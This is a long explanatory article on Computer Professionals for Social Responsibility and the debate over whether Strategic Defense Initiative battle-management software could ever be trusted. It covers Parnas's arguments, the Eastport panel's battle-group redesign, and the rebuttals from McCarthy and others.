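# Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and the software debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative

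## What did Star Wars ask of its software, and who were CPSR?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", was a United States research program, begun in 1983, on whether sensors, weapons and computers working together could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. President Ronald Reagan announced it, and the Defense Department's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) ran it. Much of the public debate was about lasers, treaties and money, but part of it was about software. Computers would have to do most of the work of directing the defense, because an attack would unfold too fast for people to do it. A group of computer scientists argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the programs. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a small organization that grew out of a mailing list in California, did much to bring that argument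 to the public. Other computer scientists, some of them just as eminent, disagreed with it.

### Two versions of the goal

For about three decades, American strategy had rested on deterrence, the threat to answer a nuclear attack with another. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, dated March 23, Reagan (1983) acknowledged that deterrence had worked but asked for a way to stop relying on it. He called on the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons to find the means of "rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". Time's *Reagan for the Defense* printed the sentence in full.

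By 1985 official documents described a more modest aim. The White House issued its first public report on the proposal that January, as Biddle reported in *A White House Report Argues for 'Star Wars'* (1985). The program was now meant to identify technologies with "potential for strengthening deterrence" and to give a future president and Congress the knowledge to decide, in the early 1990s, whether to build anything. But in his foreword to the report, Reagan (1985) still wrote of "shifting away from our current dependence upon the threat of nuclear retaliation".

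The two aims set very different standards for the software. In an attack of 10,000 warheads, a defense that stopped 99 percent would still let 100 through, enough to hit the hundred largest American cities, so it would not make nuclear weapons impotent or obsolete. But the same defense would strengthen deterrence considerably, because Soviet planners could not know which 100 warheads would get through.

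SDIO's advisers on computing had something like the second standard in mind, at least to begin with. The Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, usually called the Eastport panel, wrote in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that it did not expect the deployments of the 1990s to be "near-perfect". They would be useful if they stopped enough warheads to leave an attacker unsure of the result. The panel thought a better system was possible in the decade after 2000, one that would free the United States from relying on offensive deterrence alone.

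### One attack, phase by phase

The panel considered the physical side of the problem well understood, and its report describes an attack in some detail. The best guide to the software side is David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft software, who sat on the panel until June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) took Reagan's request literally and listed eight functions the software would have to perform to satisfy it.

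An attack begins with the boost phase, the several minutes during which a missile's engines burn. The missile is large and fragile, and sensors in orbit can find it easily because its exhaust gives off enormous energy with a distinctive signature. In that time the software has to reliably warn of an attack, determine its origin and likely targets, calculate the missiles' trajectories and start shooting.

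Shooting early is most effective because one hit destroys everything the missile carries, on the order of ten warheads plus any decoys. But only weapons already in orbit can reach a missile at this stage. The panel assumed that such a weapon, whether a high-speed projectile or a beam, would have a useful range of about 2,000 kilometers, so one orbiting platform would cover about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. Because the platforms must be spread around the whole globe, only 2.5 percent of them would be close enough to fire if every missile rose from one place. For a launch area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers, the share rises to about 10 percent.

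The software must pick the right few platforms out of a fleet in constant motion and give each its targets before the missiles' engines stop. Parnas listed this under coordinated interception, a function that continues through every phase and includes assigning particular sensors and weapons to particular targets. The aiming must also be precise, though the panel did not think the required accuracy extraordinary. A target at orbital speed moves about a meter in the time its signal takes to travel 40 kilometers, so a sensor 2,000 kilometers away registers it some 50 meters behind its true position, and the software has to correct for the lag.

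Once the engines burn out, the missile releases a "bus", a carrier that sends off the warheads, each on a slightly different path. The panel expected future buses to release decoys as well. Another of Parnas's functions, evaluating each attempt to destroy a target, matters a great deal at this point because if the software wrongly counts a missile as destroyed, it soon has ten unexpected warheads to deal with.

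In the midcourse phase, which follows and lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile, warheads and decoys coast together through space. There is more time than in the boost phase, but far more to track. The software has to tell warheads from decoys while light and heavy objects follow the same kind of path. More of the orbiting force can take part, 30 to 40 percent according to simulations the panel cited. Someone or something must also decide which warheads to attack first, so that no area ends up facing more than its local defenses can handle, and that decision requires information from the whole battle. For missiles fired from submarines, the midcourse phase may be extremely brief or absent.

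The terminal phase, when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, may last as little as 40 seconds. The air separates light decoys from heavy warheads, even if the software failed to distinguish them earlier. The most likely weapons for this phase were ground-based rockets with very high acceleration, meant to intercept the warheads while they were still high up. The remaining item on Parnas's list, detailed control of individual weapons, applies in every phase, but in this one there is hardly time to correct a mistake.

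The programs that would run all this were called battle management software, but not everyone used the term to cover the same things. The Eastport Study Group used it only for coordination, and compared the sensors and weapons to a computer's peripherals, such as printers, which can have their own software. Parnas's list also includes control of the weapons.

### How big, and how anyone would make it work

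Estimates of the software's size also varied. The Fletcher report, an early official study of missile defense chaired by James Fletcher, devoted its fifth volume to battle management. McCarthy (1985), a Stanford pioneer of artificial intelligence who thought the software critics were mistaken, cited that volume in a draft letter for an estimate of 6 to 10 million instructions. Figures in the press ran as high as 100 million lines of code. Instructions and lines are different units, but that hardly explains so wide a range. A more likely reason is that nobody had designed the system yet. As late as December 1985, the Eastport panel observed that the military's operational requirements for a strategic defense did not exist. Parnas concluded from the cost estimates that the system would be the largest software project anyone had attempted.

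The size of a program matters because of bugs, which are mistakes that make a program do the wrong thing in some circumstances. A bug may cause no trouble until those circumstances arise. It can be a slip in the code or the result of a programmer misunderstanding the world. For example, the spacecraft Gemini V came down a hundred miles from its intended landing point because a programmer had in effect ignored the motion of the Earth around the Sun. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, by Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR, contains this example and many other such failures.

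Programmers find some bugs by testing a program on cases they have thought of. Users then find more, because real conditions produce combinations that no tester imagined, and programmers repair each bug as it is discovered. Parnas knew that military programmers made such repairs in the field. They flew by helicopter to Navy ships to change software on the spot, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that housed the computers. He wrote that software becomes reliable only through such changes.

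According to Borning, a change to a program usually has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new error. A software fault delayed the first space shuttle launch at the last minute. A patch for an earlier timing bug had created a 1 in 67 chance that the onboard computers would start out of step with one another. Software that people now rely on has generally been through many rounds of failure and correction, but a missile defense would face its first real attack without corrections based on an earlier one.

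### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

CPSR began before SDI and grew out of a different concern, the danger of nuclear war. In October 1981 Severo Ornstein, a computer engineer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), sent his colleagues a message about that danger and announced a discussion list on the subject. Early in his career he had worked on SAGE, a computerized air defense system. In *Computing in the Middle Ages*, Ornstein (2019) says he sent the message because of what he saw as increasingly irresponsible statements by Alexander Haig, then Secretary of State.

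People at PARC did not usually discuss politics at work. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015), Ornstein recalled that some colleagues responded to his message by telling him he had no business raising such things there, while others replied that the country had to be strong. Those who shared his worry began to meet, and researchers and graduate students from Stanford joined them. According to Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), the group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982 and registered as a nonprofit early in 1983. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith was its first president. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied how people use machines, directed the Palo Alto chapter with John Larson.

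The founders modeled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who campaigned against nuclear war. The group had about 4,000 members in April 1981, when Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1981) covered a speech by its president, Helen Caldicott. Caldicott argued that nuclear war is a medical matter rather than a political one, because its victims could not be cured. CPSR borrowed the idea of professionals speaking from their expertise, and it copied the physicians' network of local chapters. Ornstein later wondered whether copying the chapters had been a mistake, because doctors live everywhere, while the computer researchers he hoped to recruit were concentrated around Silicon Valley and Boston.

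CPSR's members knew about computers, and their first public concern was that a computer might start a war by accident. An early advertisement in the San Jose Mercury News warned that "computer failure or human error, singly or in combination" could trigger one. Borning describes several of the incidents they could point to. In October 1960 the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system's behavior. In November 1979 simulated attack data from a tape entered the live warning system, and ten fighter aircraft took off before the alert ended six minutes later.

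The false alarm of June 3, 1980 came from a single faulty chip. A communication system tested itself by constantly sending messages in the same form as a real attack warning, with a zero where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, random numbers appeared there. Bomber crews started their engines, but the officers on duty had reasons to doubt the display and called off the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. The engineers left the system as it was, hoping to catch the error again, and it recurred three days later.

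CPSR's members disagreed somewhat about what kind of case to make. Suchman often led discussions of whether to say that militarized computing was wrong or only that it would not work. Smith strongly favored the technical argument, especially an account of what computers cannot do. Finn and DuPont see this as what set CPSR apart from other anti-nuclear groups, which questioned the ethics of the arms race but not the reliability of the machines. The technical argument also let the group find allies, such as Parnas, who did not object to weapons research as such.

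CPSR first applied the argument to the Strategic Computing Initiative, a separate program that the public often confused with SDI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched it with *Strategic Computing* (1983) to develop artificial intelligence for military uses, beginning with an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle management system for aircraft carrier groups. The two programs had similar names partly because, as Gizmodo notes, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, chose both. In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that artificial intelligence systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and that nobody should use them to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

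SDI revived the fear that a false alarm could trigger a military response. CPSR described it as "an armed early warning system" that would respond to an attack instantly. In 1980, people with three minutes to think had stopped a false alarm from going further, but a defense that waited for them would use up much of the boost phase. SDI also raised a new fear, that the system could work badly or not at all in a real attack. Parnas made that possibility his central argument when he resigned from the Eastport panel in June 1985.

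## Why did Parnas, Nelson and Redell say the software could never be trusted?

Parnas had spent more than eight years working on real-time software for military aircraft, which has to produce its results by a deadline. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), published in The New York Times on July 12, reported that Parnas had also helped develop the battle computer program for the A-7 fighter-bomber and still advised the Navy. SDIO had asked him and eight other scientists to serve on its computing panel at $1,000 a day. He went to the first meeting, thought the problem over, and on June 28, 1985 sent in his resignation with eight short papers. Seven are about whether anyone could build the software, and the eighth criticizes how the Defense Department funds research.

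The letter went to Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management. Offutt told Mohr it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable. But he said that SDIO was a research program and had asked Parnas and the others to look for new ways. He was also convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. He and Parnas more or less agreed about the software methods of 1985, but disagreed about whether research could improve them enough and whether simulation could substitute for experience.

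### The argument

Parnas wrote his papers so that people could read them in any order, and he never set out the whole case in one place. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. A large program can behave in so many ways, with so little regularity, that nobody can establish that it is correct by analyzing it or by trying out a sample of cases.
2. People come to trust large programs anyway, because they test them under realistic conditions and repair them in use.
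3. Nobody could test a missile defense under realistic conditions before an attack, or repair it during one.
4. So nobody could have good grounds, before an attack, for believing that the software would work.

Parnas explained the irregularity by comparing software with the products of older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe how most of those products behave, so a small change in the input produces a correspondingly small change in the output. If a beam bends a little under one load and slightly more under a heavier one, an engineer can be confident about the loads in between. Engineers cannot assume this about software, because a program that compares a reading with a threshold of 1 may do one thing at 0.999 and something entirely different at 1.001. A successful test at one value is therefore no evidence about the other.

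Engineers had built systems with discrete states long before computers, but those systems had so few states that their makers could test every one. Programs have far too many for that. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no values has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Computer hardware also has an enormous number of states, but manufacturers assemble it from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Programs seldom contain such repetition. Parnas considered this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

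Parnas thought the way people wrote programs made matters worse. One teacher had told him that he taught students to "think like a computer" by writing down what the machine does first, what it does next, and so on to the end. Parnas had learned the same method and had yet to find a substantial program in practical use that was organized differently. The method works on small problems, but once a program contains branches and loops, the programmer has to remember every route by which the computer might have reached a given point and what each stored value means there. When several computers work at once, there is no single sequence to think through. Programmers therefore proceed by trial and error, and companies release a program once testers are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy managers, although nobody knows that the program is correct.

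All this applies to software in general, including much that people sensibly rely on, so it cannot count against SDI on its own. A missile defense differs because it cannot be realistically tested or repaired, and the strength of the argument depends on that premise.

The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. When McCarthy complained in August 1985 that critics were calling the programs impossible to write and verify, Parnas replied that his own claim was "much weaker and safer". He was saying only that nobody could know whether the bugs were gone. Neumann (1985) printed the exchange in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an electronic digest he moderated. Parnas was partly to blame for the confusion, since the introduction to his papers mentions a belief among computer scientists that such systems "cannot be built".

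The two statements are consistent if the goal is a defense that people can rely on, and Reagan's goal required one. Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that an untrustworthy defense would not allow the United States to abandon deterrence. The software might contain no serious bugs, but if nobody could know that beforehand, no president would have reason to give up the missiles. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, a news report, says he made the same qualification before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, where he ruled out software on which the country could place "high reliance".

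### Six features of the system

Parnas listed six features of battle management software that made the general problem worse. Several involved facts the programmers could not know in advance.

The designers of a missile defense would have to guess at the characteristics of Soviet warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change some of these on the day of battle. The software would depend on those guesses, because any program that directs weapons contains assumptions about its targets. Those assumptions determine how it recognizes a target, how often it reads its sensors, and which fluctuations in the readings it discards as noise. Parnas thought "subtle but fatal errors" were likely to result.

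Nor could they know how much of their own system would still be working, because an attacker would try to disable parts of it. Engineers do write "fail-soft" software, which carries on at a reduced level when parts of a system fail. But Parnas had seen it succeed only where four conditions held:

- Past experience shows which failures are likely.
- Failures of individual components are rare and statistically independent.
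- The system has capacity to spare.
- Any deadlines are soft, so that missing one does no lasting harm.

He believed that the SDI software would meet none of them. To see why independence matters, suppose a sensor and its backup each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both will fail about once in 10,000 occasions. But if most failures come from a single cause that disables both, such as one kind of jamming, the chance of losing both is close to 1 in 100 and the backup is almost worthless. An enemy would look for such shared causes, which in ordinary engineering arise by accident.

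A missile defense has hard deadlines. Programmers often ensure they meet such deadlines by working out a schedule for the heaviest possible load and building it into the program. If updating one object's track takes a millisecond of computing, and every track needs an update each second, one processor can follow 1,000 objects but falls behind at 1,001. Designers can provide enough processors if they know the maximum number of objects, but here the attacker would determine that number. Parnas did not think anyone could predict even the worst case with confidence.

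Mistakes in the software would also be hard to find and correct. According to Parnas, nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive tests under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires tests on the ground and then in flight, where crews can imitate battle quite closely. Bugs still turn up in combat. A missile defense would have no equivalent of the flight test, and the battle would be over too quickly for the field repairs that had made other military software dependable.

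The remaining feature was size, combined with constant change. Most of the sensors and weapons would need large programs of their own, and their makers would keep modifying those programs after deployment. Any change to one program could upset another that exchanged data with it. Adams's 1990 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, gives an example of how connections cause trouble. A worldwide military command network carried messages at a satisfactory rate in routine operation, but its performance fell drastically when more regional centers joined it during an exercise.

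Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the Eastport panel in August 1985, told its members that, in his experience, every tenfold increase in a program's size brought new problems that outweighed the old ones. Experiments with prototypes of a million lines therefore could not ensure success with ten million. Horning wrote in his trip report, which Neumann published, that this surprised the panel, and that only two members, Charles Seitz and Bijoy Chatterjee, seemed to fully appreciate why software does not simply scale up.

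### Could better methods help?

Four of the papers deal with methods that might have rescued the project. Parnas had tested one of them himself, the disciplined approach to programming that academics had developed by the late 1970s. Military programmers had largely ignored it because they doubted that programs written that way would run fast enough. In 1977 the managers of two Navy research centers asked him to settle the matter by writing a second version of an existing Navy real-time program to compare with the original. They expected this Software Cost Reduction project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985.

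The project's rules required the team, before writing any code, to write down completely what the software must do and divide it into modules, each of which hides its inner workings from the others. The team also had to write a specification for each module, a precise statement of what it must do, against which people could test it or prove it correct. The team did all this, and other projects used its documents as models, but it had not yet shown that the resulting code would be reliable or meet its limits on time and memory. Parnas concluded that the methods reduce errors and the need for testing but eliminate neither.

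Parnas also concluded that the methods depend on having built something similar before. People often cannot decide what a system should do until they have one to try. They divide a program well when they can foresee the difficult design decisions, but in an entirely new problem they overlook some. His team, for instance, found it unexpectedly hard to design a module that would keep the mathematical model of the Earth's shape separate from the rest of the program, because nobody had designed one before. There was no such experience to draw on for SDI battle management.

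The project was unfinished, so it cannot show how reliable its methods would eventually make a program. It is better evidence for the point about experience, since the team ran into that difficulty while rewriting an existing program. Parnas wrote, "I am not a modest man," and claimed to understand software engineering as well as anyone he knew. But he said he could not build the SDI system even with unlimited resources, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

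Some people at SDIO had higher hopes for artificial intelligence. One of them, Major Simon Worden, said that "a human programmer can't do this", and that new AI systems would write and debug the software. Herbert Lin, a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quoted him in Technology Review.

Parnas replied to such hopes by separating two meanings of "artificial intelligence". He defined the first, AI-1, as the use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence. What counts as AI-1 keeps changing, because people stop calling a task intelligent once they understand how a program does it. He had seen outstanding work of this sort, but it relied on ordinary scientific study of one problem at a time and offered no special technique that programmers could apply to SDI.

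AI-2 is a way of programming in which the programmer asks human experts for their rules of thumb, encodes them, and adds another rule whenever a case turns up that the existing ones do not handle. Parnas trusted such programs even less than conventional ones, because the process usually produces behavior that is poorly understood and hard to predict. The success story he kept hearing about was a program that chose configurations for VAX computers, and he had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. For missile defense, the rules would also have to come from someone who could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, and Parnas doubted that anyone alive could.

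Parnas's objection to AI-2 applies only to hand-written rules, but the point about missing experts also applies to any method that learns by copying people.

Parnas saw automatic programming, in which a person writes a specification and the computer produces the program, as an old promise under a new name. The earliest paper on it that he knew of, from the 1940s, proposed a system that would punch the right holes in a paper tape when the programmer typed a short code. Later the phrase meant translating languages such as FORTRAN into machine instructions. Each advance had relieved programmers of some detail and made programs more reliable, but Parnas saw a dilemma in going further. If the specification describes the steps of a calculation, writing it is already programming, with the usual mistakes. If it describes only the desired result, people still make mistakes in writing it, and the computer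 usually generates a program that is far too slow for hard deadlines.

That left program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A proof covers every possible state without testing individual cases, so it seems to answer the argument most directly. But Parnas had seen proofs only of programs well under 500 lines long that performed neatly defined mathematical tasks. Even at the Fletcher report's low figure of 6 million instructions, the SDI software would be 12,000 times as long as a 500-line program, counting each instruction as a line. Proofs can also contain errors, as published mathematics shows, and Parnas trusted them only when they were short, polished and carefully read. A proof for SDI would be long and complicated, and probably nobody but its author would read it. It would also have to show that the software gives correct answers after an enemy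 has destroyed part of the equipment. In 20 years Parnas had come across one attempt to prove that a program would survive a hardware failure, and it rested on extremely unrealistic assumptions.

Even if mathematicians overcame all of this, they would still need a specification to prove the program against, and Parnas held that nobody could write one for SDI and know it to be right. A perfect proof that the American warning system met its specification would not have prevented the moonrise false alarm of 1960, because the specification was incomplete. Adams asks what missile defense software should do about a Soviet missile on its way to East Germany. Somebody has to think of such a case before the program can handle it. Better tools might make longer proofs possible, but they could not identify requirements that people had forgotten to include, so the missing specification is the more serious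 of the two obstacles.

### Other critics, and the panel's reaction

Lin had been working on the same question independently. In the title of a February 1985 draft, four months before Parnas resigned, he asked whether military software for missile defense was "an insoluble problem". His MIT report, *Software for ballistic missile defense*, replaced the draft later that year. He told reporters that the basic lesson was that "no program works the first time". In December, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* brought his analysis to a wider public in Scientific American, with the summary that developing reliable software "may be impossible".

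The computer scientists Greg Nelson and David Redell wrote another critique, "The Star Wars Computer System", which reached the Eastport panel within weeks of the resignation. Seitz, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, handed out copies at the August meeting that Horning attended and recommended it to his colleagues as "some well-written and intelligent criticism". Horning describes this in his trip report, in Neumann, but does not summarize Nelson and Redell's argument.

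By Horning's account, the panel had already conceded to Parnas that nobody could produce the software described in the Fletcher report with existing techniques. The members also accepted that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and program verification would not solve the problem, even in combination. But they did not feel bound by the Fletcher report, and they wanted to know whether a different design would need software that people could write.

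## How did the program's defenders answer?

Some defenders thought the critics were wrong about computer science. Others, including the Eastport panel, accepted much of the criticism and proposed redesigning the defense so that those objections would no longer apply.

### McCarthy and the telephone network

In the weeks after Parnas resigned, John McCarthy drafted a letter and several statements accusing the critics of exaggerating their expertise to help the campaign against SDI. These survive as archived drafts. The letter is dated July 31, 1985, and the addressee's name is left blank.

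In *Statement on SDI*, McCarthy (1985) responded to critics including Anthony Ralston, who had told *Science* that he saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. McCarthy answered that no principle of computer science rules out writing that many correct lines, or any other number. He was right, but Parnas wanted to know how anyone could tell that the lines were correct, and he had not appealed to any such principle. According to *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a teaching guide to the dispute (Bowyer, 2002), Parnas also said explicitly that his argument did not depend on the program's size.

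McCarthy's main example was the software AT&T introduced when it changed to electronic telephone switching. McCarthy (1985) put its length at about 10 million instructions in *Computing for SDI*. In the letter three days later, he put it at 50 million lines, with 14,000 interconnections between nodes, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI. He wrote that the software had worked from the moment AT&T turned it on, although nobody had ever tested it "in battle".

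Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive vice president at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, believed that the public telephone network had already demonstrated most of the essential features of a battle management system. Designers and maintainers at the same laboratories were less optimistic. In a letter to Congress that Adams quotes, they wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, even after rigorous tests.

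Readers of the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic newsletter, took up the comparison that December. Barry Shein of Boston University passed on stories from a friend who had worked on Bell's software in the 1970s. In them, a failure might cut off 25,000 calls in Manhattan, but each caller noticed only one lost call and dialed again, and by then a backup was running. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto thought the telephone system might well be more complex than SDI battle management would ever be. But he noted that it had run for many years before software played a significant part in it, and he did not claim that the experience applied to SDI.

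The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, compared the telephone system with SDI on seven characteristics of dependable software, in a table that Adams reproduces. The telephone system had all seven. SDI lacked five of them: extensive use, a predictable environment, minor consequences of failure, stable requirements and a well-understood predecessor. The other two, simple design and disciplined development, were unknown because nobody had built the system. The telephone network is therefore good evidence that people can build and run enormous programs, but not that such a program will work the first time an enemy attacks.

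### Simulation in place of battle

McCarthy also proposed using proof and simulation in place of battle experience. Computers could check mathematical proofs about parts of the program, which would at least answer Parnas's worry that nobody but the author would read a long proof. Engineers could simulate attacks more complex and stressful than a real one. By August, though, McCarthy was writing only that people had not fully explored what these methods could do. He also made a point critics tended to leave out, that Soviet decoys would depend on computer programs that were hard to debug too, so an attacker would face some of the same uncertainty.

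The Eastport Study Group had worked out how simulation might help. Fast simulators would run large numbers of battles to compare strategies, while slower ones would run the actual battle management programs. "Red teams" would invent attacks. Once the defense was in orbit, its operators could feed simulated data to a group of real sensors and weapons and watch how they responded. The panel expected these methods to replace traditional testing "largely (but not completely)", and only if they were applied with unprecedented thoroughness.

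In the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), the defense consultant Robert Jarrell went further than earlier defenders. He argued that simulations would be realistic tests because a program cannot distinguish the inputs of a real attack from those of a simulator. This is true of the program, but the simulator's builders have to decide what an attack looks like. If they share the programmers' mistaken idea of a Soviet decoy, the software will pass the test despite the error. Similarly, the engineers who forgot to account for the moonrise when they specified the American warning system would probably have left it out of a simulation too.

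Statistical testing has the same difficulty. If the software stops 10,000 simulated attacks without a failure, and those attacks were drawn at random from the ones it might face, its makers can be 95 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 attacks drawn the same way. That confidence does not extend to a real attack, because the enemy chooses it, probably after looking for a case the designers missed.

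SDIO planned to build a National Test Bed, a network of computers for assessing missile defenses without building them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) that the Test Bed would cost more than $900 million through 1993 and that the purchase had not gone as planned. The Eastport Study Group had advised SDIO not to rely on the Test Bed alone. The panel wanted different groups to build several simulators so that people could compare their results. It also feared that a single center would become secret and hard to enter, and that outsiders would then have little reason to trust its results.

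GAO's *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990) raised concerns about how much depended on simulation. It observed that nobody could demonstrate even the first phase of the defense outside an actual attack, so much of the evidence for it could come only from computer models. SDIO had originally required a test of the whole system, combining simulation with real prototypes and human operators, before the president's 1993 decision on whether to deploy it, but its officials now said they would not run that test in time.

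### The Eastport panel changes the system

The panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days over the summer and published its own answer in December 1985. It concluded that the computers and software for a missile defense could be built with technologies achievable in the next several years. But it called battle management the "paramount" problem of strategic defense, and it agreed with much of what Parnas had said. It expected no breakthrough that would let people write 10 million lines of error-free code, and it wrote that any software large enough for the task would contain errors. Its members therefore thought designers should reduce errors as far as they could and make the system tolerate the rest.

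The panel criticized the companies that had drawn up the first designs. SDIO had commissioned ten studies, and the designs the panel reviewed had enough sensors and weapons in the right places. But the contractors expected battle management to account for less than 5 percent of the total cost, and treated it as something they could add at the end. The panel judged such designs infeasible because they needed excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately. It told SDIO to design the whole system with the software in mind, even if that meant buying more weapons.

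The panel preferred a design that divided the defense into "battle groups", each made up of several sensor and weapon platforms within a few hundred kilometers of one another. This avoided tight coordination, the constant exchange of information that the contractors' designs depended on. Platforms within a group might compare their measurements every hundredth of a second to track missiles more accurately, but they would send only a condensed summary up the chain of command, perhaps once a second. This is possible because missiles move very slowly compared with radio signals, and information about events far outside a platform's range is of no immediate use to it.

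Without central direction, two platforms will sometimes shoot at the same missile. The panel's preliminary analysis and simulations suggested that platforms choosing their own targets during the boost phase would need about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defense. That seemed a small increase to accept for simpler software. In midcourse, however, the panel still wanted the system to decide centrally which warheads to attack first. It admitted that this coordination would be hard to test directly and that people would have to rely on simulations.

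### Does the whole work if the parts do?

The panel preferred separate battle groups mainly because people could test each one on its own. It compared them to American nuclear missiles, which nobody has ever fired all at once. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can assume about the same proportion would in a war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. If battle groups are equally independent, tests of a few can show how the whole defense will perform.

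The words "equally independent" matter because a shared fault could disable every battle group at once. Suppose a defense has 100 battle groups and each works with probability 0.8. If they fail independently, the expected number that work is 80, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so a commander can count on between 70 and 90. Suppose instead that the groups share a defect that has a 0.2 probability of disabling all of them. The expected number is still 80, but either all 100 work or none do, and the chance that none do is one in five.

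Peacetime tests may not distinguish these cases. If only a real attack can trigger the common fault, perhaps through an unfamiliar decoy or an unusually heavy load, each group will pass 20 tests out of 20, and its record will look better than the missile's 16 out of 20.

The panel tried to reduce this danger by having different companies build different groups, using different hardware and software, so that one company's mistake would not appear in every group. For example, if five companies each supply 20 groups, and each company's software has an independent 0.2 chance of failing, then the chance that all 100 groups fail is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000.

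But five companies can make the same mistake. The panel recognized this risk in a related case, "N-version programming", in which several teams write a program to the same specification and a further procedure chooses among their answers. It recommended research into whether programmers tend to make the same errors, because the method would be much less useful if they did. The panel's own design could remove many common faults in the code, but its battle groups would still share rules for exchanging information, and their makers would probably depend on the same intelligence about Soviet warheads. If that intelligence was wrong, the chance of total failure could return to something like one in five.

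### The debates at MIT and Stanford

Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, and Charles Seitz, another member, defended its position in a public debate that CPSR's Boston chapter organized at MIT in 1985. They argued that the software was feasible, and Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued against them. Jon Jacky, who reported on the debate for CPSR's newsletter, recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the national press covered it, including The New York Times.

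The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, began by describing what planners had in mind. When he mentioned that the system would keep "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, people in the audience laughed, because it is hard to keep copies of data consistent across many computers. Parnas then repeated his argument about confidence, by which he meant ordinary trust, such as trusting that a car will start. According to Bowyer, in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications cannot be known in advance. Seitz replied by arguing for a hierarchy of small groups, and Cohen suggested that the size of the software might even be made an asset.

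Cohen also cited the space shuttle as an example of a large, complex program that worked. Parnas answered that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, but the president cannot call the Soviet Union to postpone a nuclear war.

Bowyer judges that Parnas won on the technical question. He sums up the debate, in terms he admits are oversimplified, as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." That may be fair to Seitz's speech but is less fair to the panel, which proposed in its report to test the defense in parts by using independent groups. The critics still had to show that the groups would not really be independent.

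Parnas debated this at Stanford on December 19 with another panel member, his former student Richard Lipton. Dave Caulkins, a CPSR member who warned that his account might be biased, described the debate in the Arms-Discussion Digest. Lipton agreed that the system in the Fletcher report would not work, and proposed one with no central management. Each platform would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers, and treat messages from other platforms only as advice. Different companies could write the software, and Lipton joked that the KGB could write some of it. He compared the result to the American banking system, which consists of many independent parts and works reasonably well although nobody has tested it as a whole.

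Parnas replied that a fleet of platforms is still a system, whatever its designers call it. He thought the defense would need all the information it could get, so the platforms would have to interact. As an example, he described a $38,000 check that carried one bank's magnetic code and another's printed name. The two banks sent it back and forth until the money was gone. Lipton pointed out that the banking system had not collapsed. The example supported both men, because the fraud exploited a gap between the banks that tests of either one might not have revealed, but the damage stayed small. An enemy attacking a missile defense would look for a gap that allowed serious damage.

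### Catastrophic failure and the charge of a double standard

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine whether anyone could meet SDI's software requirements. Its advisory panel included Parnas and Seitz, though the agency alone was responsible for the conclusions. The agency found that dependable software would be a "formidable challenge" because realistic testing was so difficult. It also saw a significant probability that the defense would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The Heritage Foundation correctly pointed out that "significant" here meant large enough to take seriously, and that some newspapers had wrongly taken it to mean likely.

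The agency defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. For the 100 battle groups, that means 8 or fewer working when their designers expected 80. If the groups fail independently, 8 is 18 standard deviations below the average, so a catastrophic failure will practically never happen. If they all contain the common fault described above, it will happen one time in five. How seriously to take the warning therefore depends mostly on how likely common faults are.

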